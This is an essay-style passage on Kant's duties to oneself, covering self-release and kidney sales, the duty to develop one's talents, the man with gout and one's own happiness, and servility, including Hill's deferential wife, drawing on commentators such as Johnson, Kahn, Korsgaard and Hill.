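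The philosopher Shelly Kagan considered but eventually rejected an argument about kidney donation that relies on the power of self-release. If a woman has a duty to herself not to harm her body, she may waive it and give a kidney, or refuse to waive it and keep the kidney. This would explain why donation is generous but optional. Muñoz objects that if she has not waived the duty, donating seems wrong, when it ought to be permissible and even admirable. He prefers to treat the duty as a prerogative, which she can cite to justify keeping her kidney but does not forbid her to give it.

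If people can release themselves in this way, selling a kidney need not be a wrong to oneself, but only if the seller's decision is careful, informed and voluntary. A woman who has thought about the risks and has other ways of paying her debts could meet this standard. If she has no other way, her choice is harder to regard as voluntary, but she would also lose the most if buying kidneys were banned.

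## The neglected talent and the duty to improve oneself

Bans on suicide and on selling organs limit what people may do to themselves, but Kant thinks people must also improve themselves. His third example in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* is a man with a talent that could make him useful for all sorts of purposes if he worked at it (4:422–423). The man is comfortably off and prefers to enjoy himself. Kant does not name the talent, but suppose it is a gift for music, and that the man is right to think years of practice would leave him with less pleasure overall.

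Kant admits that human life could continue if everyone let their talents rust. His example is the South Sea Islanders, whom he imagines spending their lives on idleness, amusement and procreation. He was badly informed, since Pacific islanders crossed vast stretches of open ocean by reading the stars and the swell, which took years to learn. But his argument requires only that such a world be conceivable. The man's maxim of neglecting his talents fails because he cannot will that world. Kant says that the man, as a rational being, necessarily wills the development of all his powers, because they serve "all kinds of possible aims".

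### What a rational being must will

This argument takes Kant one sentence. It seems to rely on his principle about ends and means, and we can fill it out like this:

1. A rational being sets himself ends throughout his life, and cannot know in advance what they will all be.
2. Developed abilities are means to ends of almost every kind.
3. Whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power.
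4. So a rational being wills the development of his abilities.
5. If everyone neglected their talents by natural instinct, these abilities would not develop.
6. So a rational being cannot will that everyone neglect their talents.

Step 4 goes further than step 3 allows, because the principle covers only ends that a person has actually willed. A man who might one day want to cross the Sahara is not irrational for not owning a camel. Some abilities, such as reading and clear thinking, serve so many ends that a person is almost certain to need them. But the comfortable man probably already reads well, and the argument gives him little reason to develop a talent for the violin.

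It is also hard to believe that the man who neglects his talent wills the development of *all* his powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that our time, energy and interest are limited, so reason seems to require only a sensible choice among our abilities. A woman with gifts for the violin, chess and sprinting might do none of them well if she trained seriously for all three. Kant may have thought that nature gives us each talent for a purpose. In the second edition of the *Groundwork* (1786), he added "and given" to his statement that our powers are serviceable to us. Such a view would explain why no talent may go to waste, but it relies on natural purposes, as does his weak argument about self-love and suicide.

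The encyclopedia raises a further problem. If reason already requires us to develop our talents, the man is irrational as soon as he neglects his own, and he does not need to imagine a world in which everyone does the same. His irrationality also would not show that he has done anything wrong. Someone who has resolved to catch the ten o'clock train but will not leave the house is irrational too, but we would not call him immoral. Universalizing must therefore add something, but Kant does not explain what it adds.

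### The argument from happiness

The encyclopedia suggests a repair that starts from Kant's claim that every human being wills his own happiness. The comfortable man certainly wills his, since his maxim is to live for enjoyment. But he cannot be happy in any normal way unless some people develop some talents. Someone who enjoys playing the piano needs her own skill, as well as people who can build pianos and write music. Since a rational being wills the available means to his ends, the man cannot will a law under which nobody ever develops a talent.

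The man can go to concerts, eat in good restaurants and see a doctor when he is ill without learning anything himself, so prudence may give him no reason to change. But he cannot will that his maxim become a universal law, because musicians, cooks and doctors would then live by it too. He relies on them to make an effort that he refuses to make, much as the lying borrower relies on other people's honesty.

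This repair raises two problems. If the man's fault is that he lives off other people's efforts, the people with a complaint seem to be those who did the practising, but Kant wanted to show that the man fails in a duty to himself. The duty also comes to depend on what people need in order to be happy. On an island where food grew without effort, nobody fell ill and people wanted only to swim and sleep, the inhabitants could will that everyone neglect their talents. The duty would then lapse on the island, although it would still be categorical on the mainland, where nobody could escape it by making an exception for himself. Yet Kant evidently thinks that people who live as these islanders do neglect a duty.

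The encyclopedia refers readers to the philosopher Robert Johnson for this argument, but he sets it out in *Self-Improvement* (2011) only to reject it. He objects that my happiness requires other people to have skills, but does not require them to care about improving themselves. In a world where nobody made self-improvement an end, people would still learn to fish, sew and build because they wanted food, clothes and shelter. Johnson thinks the duty demands more than this, because people who let themselves go may have plenty of skills and still fail by "not taking themselves seriously enough".

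Sorin Baiasu, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Self-Improvement*), replies that the objection fails because happiness is indeterminate, as Johnson acknowledges. Baiasu makes this point about helping others, where Johnson raises the same objection. Since I don't know what help I will need, I cannot count on other people's selfish plans to provide it, so I should will that they adopt my ends as a matter of principle. Similarly, I cannot tell which skills my happiness will require, so I should not leave their development to chance.

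This explains why rational people would want everyone to train deliberately and widely, but it does not show that they would value their improvement for its own sake. People who save money on principle because they cannot foresee their needs still treat the money as a means. Johnson's objection therefore still seems to hold. It also fits Wood's view that the universal law formula can rule out the comfortable man's maxim without establishing a positive duty.

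### Whether reason cares about talent

The encyclopedia also mentions a different interpretation, by the American philosopher Adam Cureton. In *Sovereign Reason*, Cureton (2025) argues that reason involves much more than logic and the calculation of self-interest. He holds that our mental powers include active tendencies and interests. For example, the power of understanding includes a tendency to try to make sense of the world, even when nobody asks us to. Reason likewise includes interests in gaining knowledge, promoting justice, relieving suffering, forming friendships and developing our natural talents. Cureton says that to have reason is already to care about these things for their own sake.

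If he is right, a rational being wills the development of his talents whether or not it makes him happier, so the islanders would have a reason to learn something. The objection about developing every talent also loses its force, since a person can care about his talents without perfecting each of them, just as he can care about his friends without seeing them all every day.

But it is again unclear what universalizing adds, because the man would already have an interest in developing his gift before he imagined everyone neglecting theirs. He might also deny that he has any such interest. Since many people enjoy doing nothing as well as getting better at things, Cureton has to show that the tendency to improve belongs to reason while the tendency to be idle is only an inclination. He also has to show that the comfortable man has the tendency to improve even if he never notices it.

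### Furthering one's own humanity

Kant's second argument, based on the humanity formula, is that neglecting one's gifts may be compatible with *preserving* humanity in one's own person but not with *furthering* it (4:430). In the Doctrine of Virtue, he compares perfect duties to oneself with looking after one's health, and imperfect ones with becoming prosperous (6:419). By this comparison, the comfortable man fulfils his perfect duties to himself but chooses to neglect the imperfect duty to develop his talents.

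The *Groundwork* argument again appeals to the ends of nature. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (an older English title for the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue) offers an argument that does not need this appeal (6:392). The power to set ends distinguishes human beings from animals, so anyone who makes humanity in his own person an end must also want the power to carry out ends of all sorts. A man who has never learned to read music, cook or speak a foreign language can still set himself ends, but many that he might have chosen are out of his reach.

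Kant says that this duty holds "even without regard to the advantage" that self-improvement brings. Reason advises someone to learn bookkeeping if he wants to run a shop, but it also commands him to overcome his ignorance whatever his goals, so that he may be worthy of the humanity in him (6:387). Later in the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant adds that a person has a duty to be a useful member of the world (6:446). Kant counts this as a duty to oneself, although it sounds like a duty to others, because being useful belongs to the worth of humanity in one's own person.

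The humanity argument suits a duty to oneself better than the argument from happiness, and it applies on the island as well as on the mainland. Its weak point is the step from respecting a capacity to enlarging it. The comfortable man could say that he sets ends every day, such as hearing a new opera, and nearly always achieves them. Kant needs to show that the man should want to be capable of more, but the passage about furthering humanity mostly assumes this.

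Johnson also rejects arguments that rest on the value of humanity. He holds instead that people who respect themselves and others would, in the right circumstances, accept a principle of self-improvement under which each person owes the duty to himself. This argument doesn't require proof that humanity has absolute worth. The comfortable man may still ask why self-respect requires him to practise, and the answer depends on how much we include in the idea of self-respect.

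Kant and Johnson both think nobody can fulfill this duty for someone else. Johnson points out that someone who cared only about the overall good might have to develop other people's abilities instead of his own. The comfortable man could pay for a gifted child's violin lessons, which might produce more good music than his own practice would. Kant could praise this as generosity, but it would not make up for the man's neglect of himself. Kant calls it contradictory to make another person's perfection one's duty (6:386), because her perfection consists in setting her own ends according to her own idea of duty, and only she can do that. This argument is convincing about a person's choice of ends, but less so about her violin technique, which a good teacher can improve.

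### Choosing between two careers

Suppose Ines is nineteen, clever with her hands and good at mathematics. She can train as a furniture maker or study engineering. Kant leaves this choice to her own reflection on how she wants to live and whether she has the powers that life requires (6:445). His examples are a craft, commerce and a learned profession. Ines may choose furniture because she loves working with wood, even if she would have been a better engineer, and she may then do little with her mathematics. She can properly decide on the basis of her inclinations and her own benefit. No principle of reason determines how good a furniture maker she must become.

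If she chose neither career because she had decided to make nothing of herself, she would violate the duty, even if she had inherited a fortune. She would also violate it if she enrolled on a course to please her parents but resolved to learn nothing. If she trained to forge antiques, she would develop her talent but break a different duty.

A lazy month differs from the comfortable man's neglect, for a reason Kant gives at 6:390. Fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit, which he writes as +*a*. Failing to act on it is usually only a lack of merit, or 0, but it counts as −*a* when the person makes it a principle not to comply. Ines earns no merit in a month when she skips her classes, but the comfortable man's neglect counts as −*a* because he has adopted it as a policy.

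It is less clear whether Ines may skip an afternoon's practice just because the sun is shining. Kant says that perfect duties allow no exception in favour of inclination (4:421n), and *Kant on Imperfect Duties* infers that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions. But in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:390) Kant says that latitude is not a permission to make exceptions to the maxim, only a permission to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love for one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours. On a strict reading, Ines could leave the workshop to look after her sick father, but not to go swimming.

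The strict reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's remark, in the same passage, that the law cannot fix how we should act or how much we should do. Ines's maxim is to improve her skill, and it does not mention any particular afternoon, so she makes no exception to it if she goes swimming and returns to work the next day. She would make one if she decided that it did not apply to her in summer.

Even on the strict reading, Ines does not have to give all her time to others. The philosopher Katja Vogt argues that the duty to cultivate one's non-moral abilities significantly limits what one owes to others. Ines may finish her apprenticeship instead of spending every evening at a food bank, and she can defend this choice without appealing to her own happiness. Her duty to herself protects training that will probably benefit her, although that benefit is not the reason for the duty.

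Critics of Kant's distinction say that it misclassifies some duties of aid. If Ines passes a drowning child on her way to the workshop, she seems to have no latitude about whether to help. *In Defense of (Kantian) Imperfect Duty* (Hope, 2026) argues that this objection fails. The objection is less pressing for talents in any case, since people rarely have to practise a particular skill at a particular moment. When they do, as with a surgeon preparing for tomorrow's operation, they usually owe it to someone else.

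Circumstances also affect how much a person can do. A mother with two jobs may only have time to read for a few minutes before she falls asleep. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Johnson denies that his argument blames poor people for their poverty, or that failing to improve oneself matters more than the injustices that prevent self-improvement. But he holds that people with few opportunities must still make what they can of themselves.

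### Abilities and character

So far the duty concerns what Kant calls natural perfection, or developed abilities. He distinguishes it from moral perfection, which is doing one's duty because it is one's duty (6:386–387, 6:392–393). A person can have one without the other. A skilled pickpocket has trained his hands and his observation, while an honest man may be clumsy and ignorant.

The two are connected, because we need understanding to grasp what duty requires and practical skills to carry it out. Someone who wants to help at road accidents should learn first aid. But Kant tells us to prepare for all sorts of possible ends, so he does not treat abilities only as tools for doing our other duties. Johnson likewise defends a duty of self-improvement that does not derive from any other duty. If the duty did derive from another, Ines might have to justify her furniture-making by showing that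 it made her a better person.

The duty to improve morally also allows a different latitude from the duty to develop one's talents. Ines may develop one ability and neglect another, but she may not choose to be honest and neglect fairness. Kant still calls the duty of moral improvement indeterminate, because the law can require us to strive for a pure motive but cannot require us to have one on each occasion. Nobody can be certain of his own motives, even for a single action. A man too timid to commit a crime may mistake his timidity for virtue, and someone who has led a long and blameless life may just have been lucky enough to escape temptation. Kant therefore makes examining one's own heart the first command of all duties to oneself (6:441). The comfortable man could record himself playing the violin and hear whether he had improved, but he has no comparable way to check his motives.

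## The man with gout and one's own happiness

The comfortable man neglects his talents to enjoy himself. Early in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:399), Kant describes another man, who puts enjoyment ahead of his own happiness. He has gout, a disease that causes attacks of severe joint pain, often in the foot, and that rich food and alcohol make worse. He knows this, but chooses to eat what he likes now and put up with the pain later.

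Kant doesn't find this surprising. Pursuing happiness as a whole usually means frustrating some inclinations, and nobody can form a definite idea of what that happiness would be. But the man knows what the meal in front of him will taste like. He calculates that if he eats it, he at least won't have given up a present pleasure for a happiness that good health may never bring.

Kant introduces the case by saying that securing one's own happiness is a duty, "at least indirectly". People with many worries and unmet needs are more easily tempted to do wrong. A man whose gout has kept him awake all night may shout at his servants, and a man who can't pay his rent may think of making a lying promise. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:93), Kant adds that health, skill and wealth also help people carry out their duties.

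Kant ends with the stronger claim that even if the man's general wish for happiness doesn't move him, and health counts for little in his reckoning, there is still a law that he should promote his happiness from duty. Only then would his conduct have moral worth. This doesn't obviously fit with what Kant said at the start. If happiness matters only because misery leads to wrongdoing, we would expect a law about avoiding temptation, not one about promoting happiness.

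### Why one's own happiness is not an obligatory end

Twelve years later, in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:385–388), Kant asks which ends we have a duty to adopt. He names the happiness of others and one's own perfection, which includes developing one's talents. He insists that we cannot swap them and make our own happiness and other people's perfection our duties.

Kant argues that duty constrains a person to adopt an end reluctantly. Everyone by nature already wants to be happy, so he thinks it would be a contradiction to call one's own happiness a duty.

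Kant therefore treats one's own happiness quite differently from the happiness of others. Suppose the man's neighbour also has gout. If the man cooks him a bowl of porridge, he acts on a direct duty to care about his neighbour's happiness and may earn merit. If he cooks the same porridge for himself, he fulfils at most an indirect duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's long list of things Kant thinks we owe ourselves includes moderation in food and drink and staying out of poverty, but not happiness.

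Kant considers the objection that we have a duty to pursue health and a decent income, since pain and poverty are great temptations to do wrong (6:388). He replies that in this case a person's real end is his own morality, and his happiness is only a means of removing obstacles to it. The person may use this means because nobody has a right to demand that he sacrifice his ends, provided they are not immoral. So he may have an indirect duty to guard against poverty, but he has no duty to become well off for its own sake.

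Some writers had tried to include happiness among our duties by appealing to "moral happiness", the contentment that comes from having behaved well. Kant replies that a person who can feel happy merely because he is upright already has the moral perfection he is supposed to pursue (6:387). Moral happiness therefore belongs with perfection, and it remains an open question whether the man with gout has a duty to himself to relieve his pain.

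### How an indirect duty binds

Timmermann denies that indirect duties are a separate kind of duty. Someone who posts a cheque to Oxfam is fulfilling a duty to help others. He has no further "duty to fill in a cheque", because he could have given cash instead. On this view, the man with gout has a duty to treat his servants decently, and eating porridge makes this easier but has no moral importance of its own.

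Alix Cohen gives indirect duties more weight. *Kant and the duty to promote one's own happiness*, by Kahn, reports her argument that they bind us because they are means to the direct duty of perfecting ourselves. We ought to take the necessary means to any end we ought to pursue, so we ought to look after our own happiness. Kahn replies that happiness is not a *necessary* means. Dieters find it easier to keep to their diets if they don't buy cookies, but they can also do so in a house full of cookies. Cohen anticipated this objection and answered that happiness is necessary for human beings, given their nature, even if other rational beings could do without it. Kahn thinks human beings can do without it too, and Kant's own example of the grieving man who still helps others supports this view.

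Kahn is right that one can do one's duty while miserable, but this doesn't make precautions optional. A recovering gambler can walk past a casino every evening without going in, but if he takes that route for no good reason, we may doubt that he is serious about giving up gambling. Likewise, a man who knows that pain makes him cruel, and still eats ham that he knows will bring on an attack of gout, isn't taking his duty to his servants seriously. Cohen could therefore speak of reasonable precautions instead of necessary means. The duty would then vary from person to person, and someone whom pain made gentler might not have it at all.

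Such an indirect duty can also limit what people owe others. On the strict reading of imperfect duties, Ines the furniture maker could not leave her workshop just to go for a swim. But if she is so tired that she has begun to resent everyone around her, an afternoon at the lake may help her do what she owes them.

Pinheiro Walla, in *Local Desire Satisfaction and Longterm Wellbeing* (2015), objects that Timmermann's account produces too many indirect duties. On his account, if I have to take off my shoes to help you out of a pond, I have an indirect duty to take them off. Timmermann could accept this, since he regards "indirect duty" as only a way of talking about means. Pinheiro Walla suggests that the term applies to feelings and dispositions that we cannot produce on command, such as sympathy and the natural wish to be happy. We can't have a duty to feel them, but we can cultivate them,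 and they make our duties easier.

### Whether the man is imprudent

Allen Wood thinks the man with gout fails in prudence. In Wood's version, the man is tempted by brandy. He knows how to leave the liquor cabinet alone, but he does not put his happiness as a whole ahead of a momentary impulse. This is the natural way to describe him, but if imprudence were his only fault, it would be unclear why Kant says he ought to act from duty.

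Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, calls the example "muddled" because Kant lets the man doubt whether giving up the meal will make him happier. If he has good reason to doubt this, it may be rational for him to eat. Suppose the meal would give him 10 units of pleasure and an attack would take away 30. If refusing the meal is certain to prevent an attack, he gives up 10 units to save 30, and he ought to refuse. If refusing reduces the chance of an attack by only 20 percentage points, he gives up 10 to save an average of 6, so he does better to eat. But then the indirect duty is weak as well, because refusing does little to prevent the misery that might tempt him to do wrong.

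Korsgaard suspects that Kant was really thinking of a man who makes excuses. Tempted by ham, he asks how anyone knows that health leads to happiness, until the thought of his duty strengthens his resolve. She points out that this doesn't quite work either, since he can use the same excuse against duty and persuade himself that the ham won't make him rude to the servants, just as he persuaded himself that it wouldn't hurt him.

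Pinheiro Walla thinks the man's doubts may be reasonable. He has eaten and drunk too much for years, so getting better would mean giving up most of what he enjoys, and even then his health might never be very pleasant. She reads Kant as holding that people act for pleasure whenever they are not acting from duty. If so, choosing the meal may be prudent, and she points out that Kant never calls the man irrational. This fits Kant's remark a few pages earlier that if nature had meant reason to make us happy, instinct would have done the job better (4:395).

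On her reading, the man breaks a duty to himself. Kant denies that we have a direct duty to secure our happiness because we already want it. This man's natural concern for his long-term well-being has failed, so that reason no longer applies, and he acquires a direct duty to look after his health. This would explain why Kant writes "at *least* indirectly".

Pinheiro Walla can also answer part of Korsgaard's complaint. The man with gout may doubt that refusing the meal will keep him healthy, or that being healthy will make him happy. Kant mentions only the second doubt. If refusing the meal does protect the man's health, he could have a duty to protect it even if he gets little pleasure from it.

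But this duty is no longer really a duty to be happy. Pinheiro Walla accepts this and says the man has to protect the conditions of his moral integrity and agency. She cites Kant's view that the pain and illness gluttony causes are not what make it a vice (6:427). To make sense of Kant's statement that the man should promote his *happiness*, she distinguishes what a person happens to want from an objective kind of happiness, which consists in meeting basic human needs. Her reading makes the passage more coherent, but it departs from Kant's usual definition of happiness as the satisfaction of a person's own inclinations.

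### Benevolence to oneself

Kant returns to the subject in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:451), where he argues for a duty of benevolence. I want everyone else to be benevolent to me, so I ought to be benevolent to them. But a law has to be universal, and "all others with the exception of myself would not be all". The law must therefore include me among the people to whom I am benevolent.

Kant says that I have no obligation to love myself, because I do so unavoidably, and so he gives me no duty to promote my own happiness. The law only "permits you to be benevolent to yourself", on condition that you are benevolent to everyone else too. For example, a woman who divides a cake among four people may keep a quarter for herself as long as the others also get their share.

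The permission means that a good person need not disregard her own interests. Paul Guyer thinks Kant goes further here. As Kahn quotes him, Guyer says Kant "finally concedes" that pursuing my own happiness can, in the right circumstances, be part of my duty to pursue everyone's. Kahn objects that Kant explicitly denies this in the passage.

Kahn is right about what Kant says, but Guyer's conclusion follows more naturally from Kant's premises. If I ought to promote the happiness of all, and "all" includes me, then I ought to promote my own. Kant avoids this conclusion only by claiming that people unavoidably love themselves, so his position depends on whether this is true in the sense he needs.

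### Kahn's case for a direct duty

Kahn argues that it is not, and that Kant's own views show why:

1. People can give up their happiness in order to do their duty. Kant holds that virtue and happiness are different things and that anyone who ought to do something can do it. Thomas More, who went to the scaffold in 1535 after refusing to swear allegiance to Henry VIII's Act of Succession, probably saw himself as making such a sacrifice.
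2. Wanting to do something does not prevent it from being a duty. Kant says that we have a duty to preserve our lives, and that everyone also has an immediate inclination to do so (4:397).
3. People can also give up their happiness for a single desire, as the man with gout does.
4. So people pursue their happiness "unavoidably" only in the sense that they always have a strong inclination towards it, and they can fail to act on this inclination.
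5. Kant thinks a person can have a duty only if he also has some inclination that could lead him away from it. People do have such inclinations where their own happiness is concerned, so Kant's argument against a duty to promote it fails.

Kahn illustrates the third step with Sir Leicester Dedlock, the baronet with gout in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. Sir Leicester can eat sausage and ham, or he can have a bowl of porridge and go to bed. He tells himself that he may feel ill tomorrow anyway, that he may die in the night, or that someone may invent a cure, and he eats the ham.

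A defender of Kant could reply that Sir Leicester still has happiness as an end but pursues it badly, and that Kant's claim concerns which ends we adopt, not whether we act on them consistently. But adopting an end involves more than wanting something. Korsgaard asks what Kant could mean by saying that we have the end of happiness by natural necessity. If he means that we necessarily *will* it, this conflicts with his view that each of us adopts ends freely (6:381). If he means only that we necessarily *desire* it, then it is one desire among others, and we still have to decide whether to make it our end. We could then have a duty to do so.

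Kant argues that people cannot have a duty to pursue happiness because they inevitably pursue it. Korsgaard also objects that the same reasoning would rule out imperatives of prudence to pursue it, yet Kant thinks that there are such imperatives and that people ignore them. This supports Kahn, since prudential advice and duty both require that a person could do otherwise.

Kahn still has to show that the duty exists. He imagines two friends, Clare and Carstone, at an amusement park. They decide together what to do, and Carstone doesn't bully or manipulate Clare, but they end up going on all his favourite rides and eating all his favourite food. Clare has no special reason to favour him, such as his birthday or a wrong to make up for. She argues for what he likes because she thinks his happiness matters more than hers. Kahn thinks she is making a moral mistake, even though she has a pleasant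 enough day. He argues that all rational beings have equal worth, and that one way of valuing people is to value their happiness. Clare therefore undervalues the humanity in her own person when she ranks her happiness below Carstone's.

Kahn does not object to every sacrifice. A father who gives up travelling to bring up his daughter may be choosing between two things he wants for himself. People can also have good reasons to give up their happiness, especially if it depends on something immoral.

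Clare does seem to be making a mistake, but the mistake may be in her opinion of herself rather than her choice of rides. If she recognized that her happiness matters as much as Carstone's and still chose his rides out of kindness, Kahn would have less to object to, although she would enjoy the day no more than before. Kahn's argument therefore supports a duty not to discount one's own happiness better than it supports a duty to increase it.

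It also doesn't apply directly to Sir Leicester, who isn't comparing himself with anyone. Kahn suggests that a similar argument might be made about how a person values his present and future well-being. This argument would fit Sir Leicester's case well, because he treats tomorrow's pain as if it belonged to someone less important, but Kahn does not work it out. The British philosopher Alison Hills takes a more direct approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues for a duty to promote one's own well-being that nobody can waive, and bases it on our susceptibility to pain. Such a duty would give Sir Leicester a reason to eat the porridge even if no one else existed.

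### Whether Kantian morality neglects the agent

The American philosopher Michael Slote argued in *From Morality to Virtue* (1992) that Kantian ethics devalues the person who has to act on it. Suppose my colleague and I have headaches and there is one painkiller left. If I give it to her, I act on a duty to promote her happiness. If I take it myself, my act is merely permissible, even if my headache is much worse. My pain gives other people a moral reason to help me but gives me no direct duty to help myself. This is awkward for Kant, who thinks that my humanity is worth as much as my colleague's.

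Kant would say that people already care enough about themselves. This is true of most people, but not of Clare. It explains why we seldom need such a duty, but it doesn't show that we don't have one.

Timmermann offers a better reply, although he is not discussing Slote. He thinks morality came to look one-sided when philosophers reduced it to our treatment of other people, and that duties to oneself restore the balance. In an example he takes from Jack Meiland, a man who cannot swim sees someone drowning. We would usually say the man has a right to stay on the bank. Timmermann thinks a right alone cannot outweigh an apparent duty to attempt a rescue, and that the man may stay because he has a duty to himself not to throw his life away.

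This reply works well when a person's life, dignity or abilities are at stake, but it does not help with the headache. Timmermann himself stresses that duties to oneself are not about well-being. A woman could keep her self-respect and practise the violin every day without ever allowing herself any fun, and on his account she might not have failed in any duty.

Kant comes closer to answering Slote when he discusses the miser (6:432–434), who has plenty of money but leaves his own true needs unmet. Kant says the miser violates a duty to himself, and Pinheiro Walla infers that we owe ourselves a certain amount of comfort because we are rational beings who also have animal needs. But Kant's main complaint is that the miser has become a slave to his possessions when he should be their master. It is less clear that Kant objects to the lost enjoyment itself. So a Kantian who thinks my headache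 should matter morally to me as well as to my colleague has good reason to accept Kahn's duty, at least as a duty not to discount one's own happiness.

### Four roles for one's own benefit

A person's own benefit can enter a moral decision in several ways, which critics of Kant sometimes treat as one. The man with gout can illustrate all of them.

| Role of the benefit | How it applies to the man with gout | Kant's view |
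|---|---|---|
| Motive | He refuses the meal because he wants to feel well | Permissible, but without moral worth |
| Permitted end | He makes his comfort one of his goals | Permissible if he also cares about others and keeps his other duties |
| Means to duty | Being free of pain helps him treat his servants decently | An indirect duty |
| Ground of duty | He has a moral duty to refuse because refusing will make him happier | Rejected |

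More than one of these can apply at once. If the man with gout refuses the meal because pain makes him cruel, his comfort is a means to duty. He may also look forward to a good night's sleep while still acting from duty.

We can tell the roles apart by imagining that the benefit disappears. If the man's only motive were to feel well, he would now eat the ham. If his comfort mattered as a means, he would lose his indirect duty to refuse it, but he would still have to treat his servants decently. If his benefit were the ground of the duty, he would have no duty left. Kant's objection to basing morality on self-interest applies only to this last role. Kant also objects to self-interest as a motive when it leads people to break their duties, but he doesn't think acting on it is always wrong.

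Kahn's proposal would make one's own happiness a required end instead of a permitted one. Sir Leicester would have to promote his own happiness because he is a rational being whose worth equals anyone else's. Kant already gives this reason for caring about other people's happiness. He could therefore have accepted a direct duty to promote one's own happiness without basing morality on self-interest.

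## The deferential wife and self-respect

Clare's mistake at the amusement park lasts for an afternoon, but some people live for years as if they counted for less than everyone else. Kant calls this servility, and in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:434–437) he argues that it violates a perfect duty to oneself.

Kant says that we can measure a human being in two ways. As an animal, he is one of the many products of the earth and has only an ordinary value. As a person, he is "exalted above all price", can demand respect from every other rational being and can consider himself anyone's equal. His insignificance as an animal should never lower his opinion of himself as a person. Kant denies that a person can release others from the respect they owe him the way a lender can cancel a debt. A person must not forfeit this respect, so he may not pursue his aims by cringing or acting as if he were begging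 for favour.

Kant then tells us not to become other people's vassals, let them trample on our rights with impunity, or run up debts for which we can't give full security. He also tells us not to flatter, beg or accept favours we could do without. He ends by saying that whoever makes himself a worm cannot complain when people tread on him.

### Price and dignity

These commands rest on the contrast between price and dignity in the *Groundwork* (4:434–435). In a passage that McManus quotes in *Kant’s Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant also distinguishes two kinds of price. Things that meet general human needs, such as skill and diligence at work, have a market price, and things that merely suit a taste, such as wit and a lively imagination, have a fancy price. A host may value one guest for her cooking and another for his jokes, but could replace either if someone better came along. A servile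 person thinks of himself entirely this way, as worth having around only while he is useful or pleasant to others.

Kant seems to give two accounts of where dignity comes from. *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’* points out that he attributes dignity to humanity so far as it is capable of morality, but elsewhere to a person so far as he fulfils all his duties. The difference affects how we read the remark about the worm. If dignity depended on good conduct, a servile man would lose some of his dignity by breaking his duty to himself, and people who trod on him might do him no wrong.

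Most Kantians base dignity on the capacity for morality. Zhao shares this view in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others*, and understands respect for the dignity of humanity as valuing a potential for morality that all human beings have. This makes better sense of the duty of self-respect, because if a man destroyed his dignity by cringing once, he would have nothing left to respect and no reason to stop. *Wer sich aber zum Wurm macht*, a German article named after Kant's remark, likewise argues that people ought not to step on those who behave like worms.

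### Two kinds of respect

People often say both that everyone deserves respect and that respect has to be earned. In 1977 Stephen Darwall explained how both can be true by distinguishing two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving something its proper weight when we decide what to do, and we owe it equally to all persons. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and some people deserve more of it than others. A judge may think very little of a burglar's character, but she must still listen to his defence and may not mock him.

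The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes recognising one's own worth as a person from valuing the good features of one's own character. It also describes a disagreement about what self-respect requires. On a subjective view, people respect themselves as long as they value themselves by their own standards. On an objective view, some attitudes and actions show self-respect whatever standards a person has. A woman whose ideal is to obey her husband could therefore respect herself on the first view and lack self-respect on the second.

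### Hill's contented wife

Hill, in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973, reprinted 1991), asked whether servility could be as much a vice as arrogance. He thought there was something morally defective about a submissive housewife, but he saw that if she sacrifices only her own interests, we seem to have no right to complain.

Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* quotes at length Hill's description of the deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to another city for his career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy and proud to serve him. Hill also rules out several innocent explanations. She loves her husband, but her conduct is not simply an expression of love. She doesn't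 defer to him in order to be happy, or in exchange for his deference in other matters.

The deferential wife is a harder case than the flatterers Kant had in mind. He condemns people who belittle their own moral worth to win someone's favour (6:436), but she wants nothing in return for her deference.

Her marriage may pass a test based on happiness. Suppose that moving to the new city would lower her happiness by 8 units, because she would miss her friends, and raise her husband's by 5. Someone who looks only at happiness will advise them to stay. But if she has learned to care so little about her friendships that moving would lower her happiness by only 2, the same person will advise them to go. The more she discounts herself, the more easily her marriage passes the test. We could reply that her life lacks something good even though she doesn't miss it. But people may give up many good things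 for those they love, so we would still have to explain why she should not give up this one.

Hill thinks the wife's mistake concerns her moral status. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered* (1982), he restates his suggestion that people can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights. The wife may not know she has these rights, perhaps because she thinks a wife isn't allowed to say no. Or she may know she has them but value them too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other characters from the original essay. Hill's "Uncle Tom" is a Black man who defers to white people and shows contempt for Black people, and his "Self-Deprecator" is so ashamed of himself that he is content for others to use him. The Self-Deprecator seems to confuse Darwall's two kinds of respect. Even if he is right that he has achieved little, he is wrong to think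 that this lowers his standing as a person.

Hill accepts that it sounds absurd to say people can violate their own rights, so he does not argue that the wife wrongs herself in that way. His argument, which Hay summarises in *The Obligation to Resist Oppression* (2011), goes roughly as follows:

1. Morality gives every person an equal status, with certain basic rights.
2. Everyone ought to have a proper regard for morality.
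3. A person who has this regard will acknowledge and value the status that morality gives her, as well as the status it gives others.
4. The wife systematically behaves as if she did not have this status, because she doesn't know about it or doesn't care.
5. So she lacks a proper regard for morality, even if she never violates anyone else's rights.

The third step is open to doubt. A taxpayer who never bothers to claim an allowance does not show contempt for tax law, and the wife might likewise respect morality without caring what it entitles her to. The comparison works only if the wife admits that she is entitled to something. A taxpayer who told people that women could not claim the allowance would be misrepresenting the law. Hill's argument is therefore stronger against a wife who denies that she is her husband's equal than against one who knows that she is but doesn't mind being treated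 otherwise.

### Deferring knowingly

Some wives may defer for reasons they have thought through. Garnett points out that many women accept unequal marriages because their other options are worse. A wife who keeps quiet because she could not pay the rent alone may fully understand her own worth. Garnett compares her to someone who hands over her purse to a mugger, since in both cases the obstacle is outside the victim's mind. To isolate the harder problem, he asks us to imagine a wife who faces no such pressure and sincerely believes in deference.

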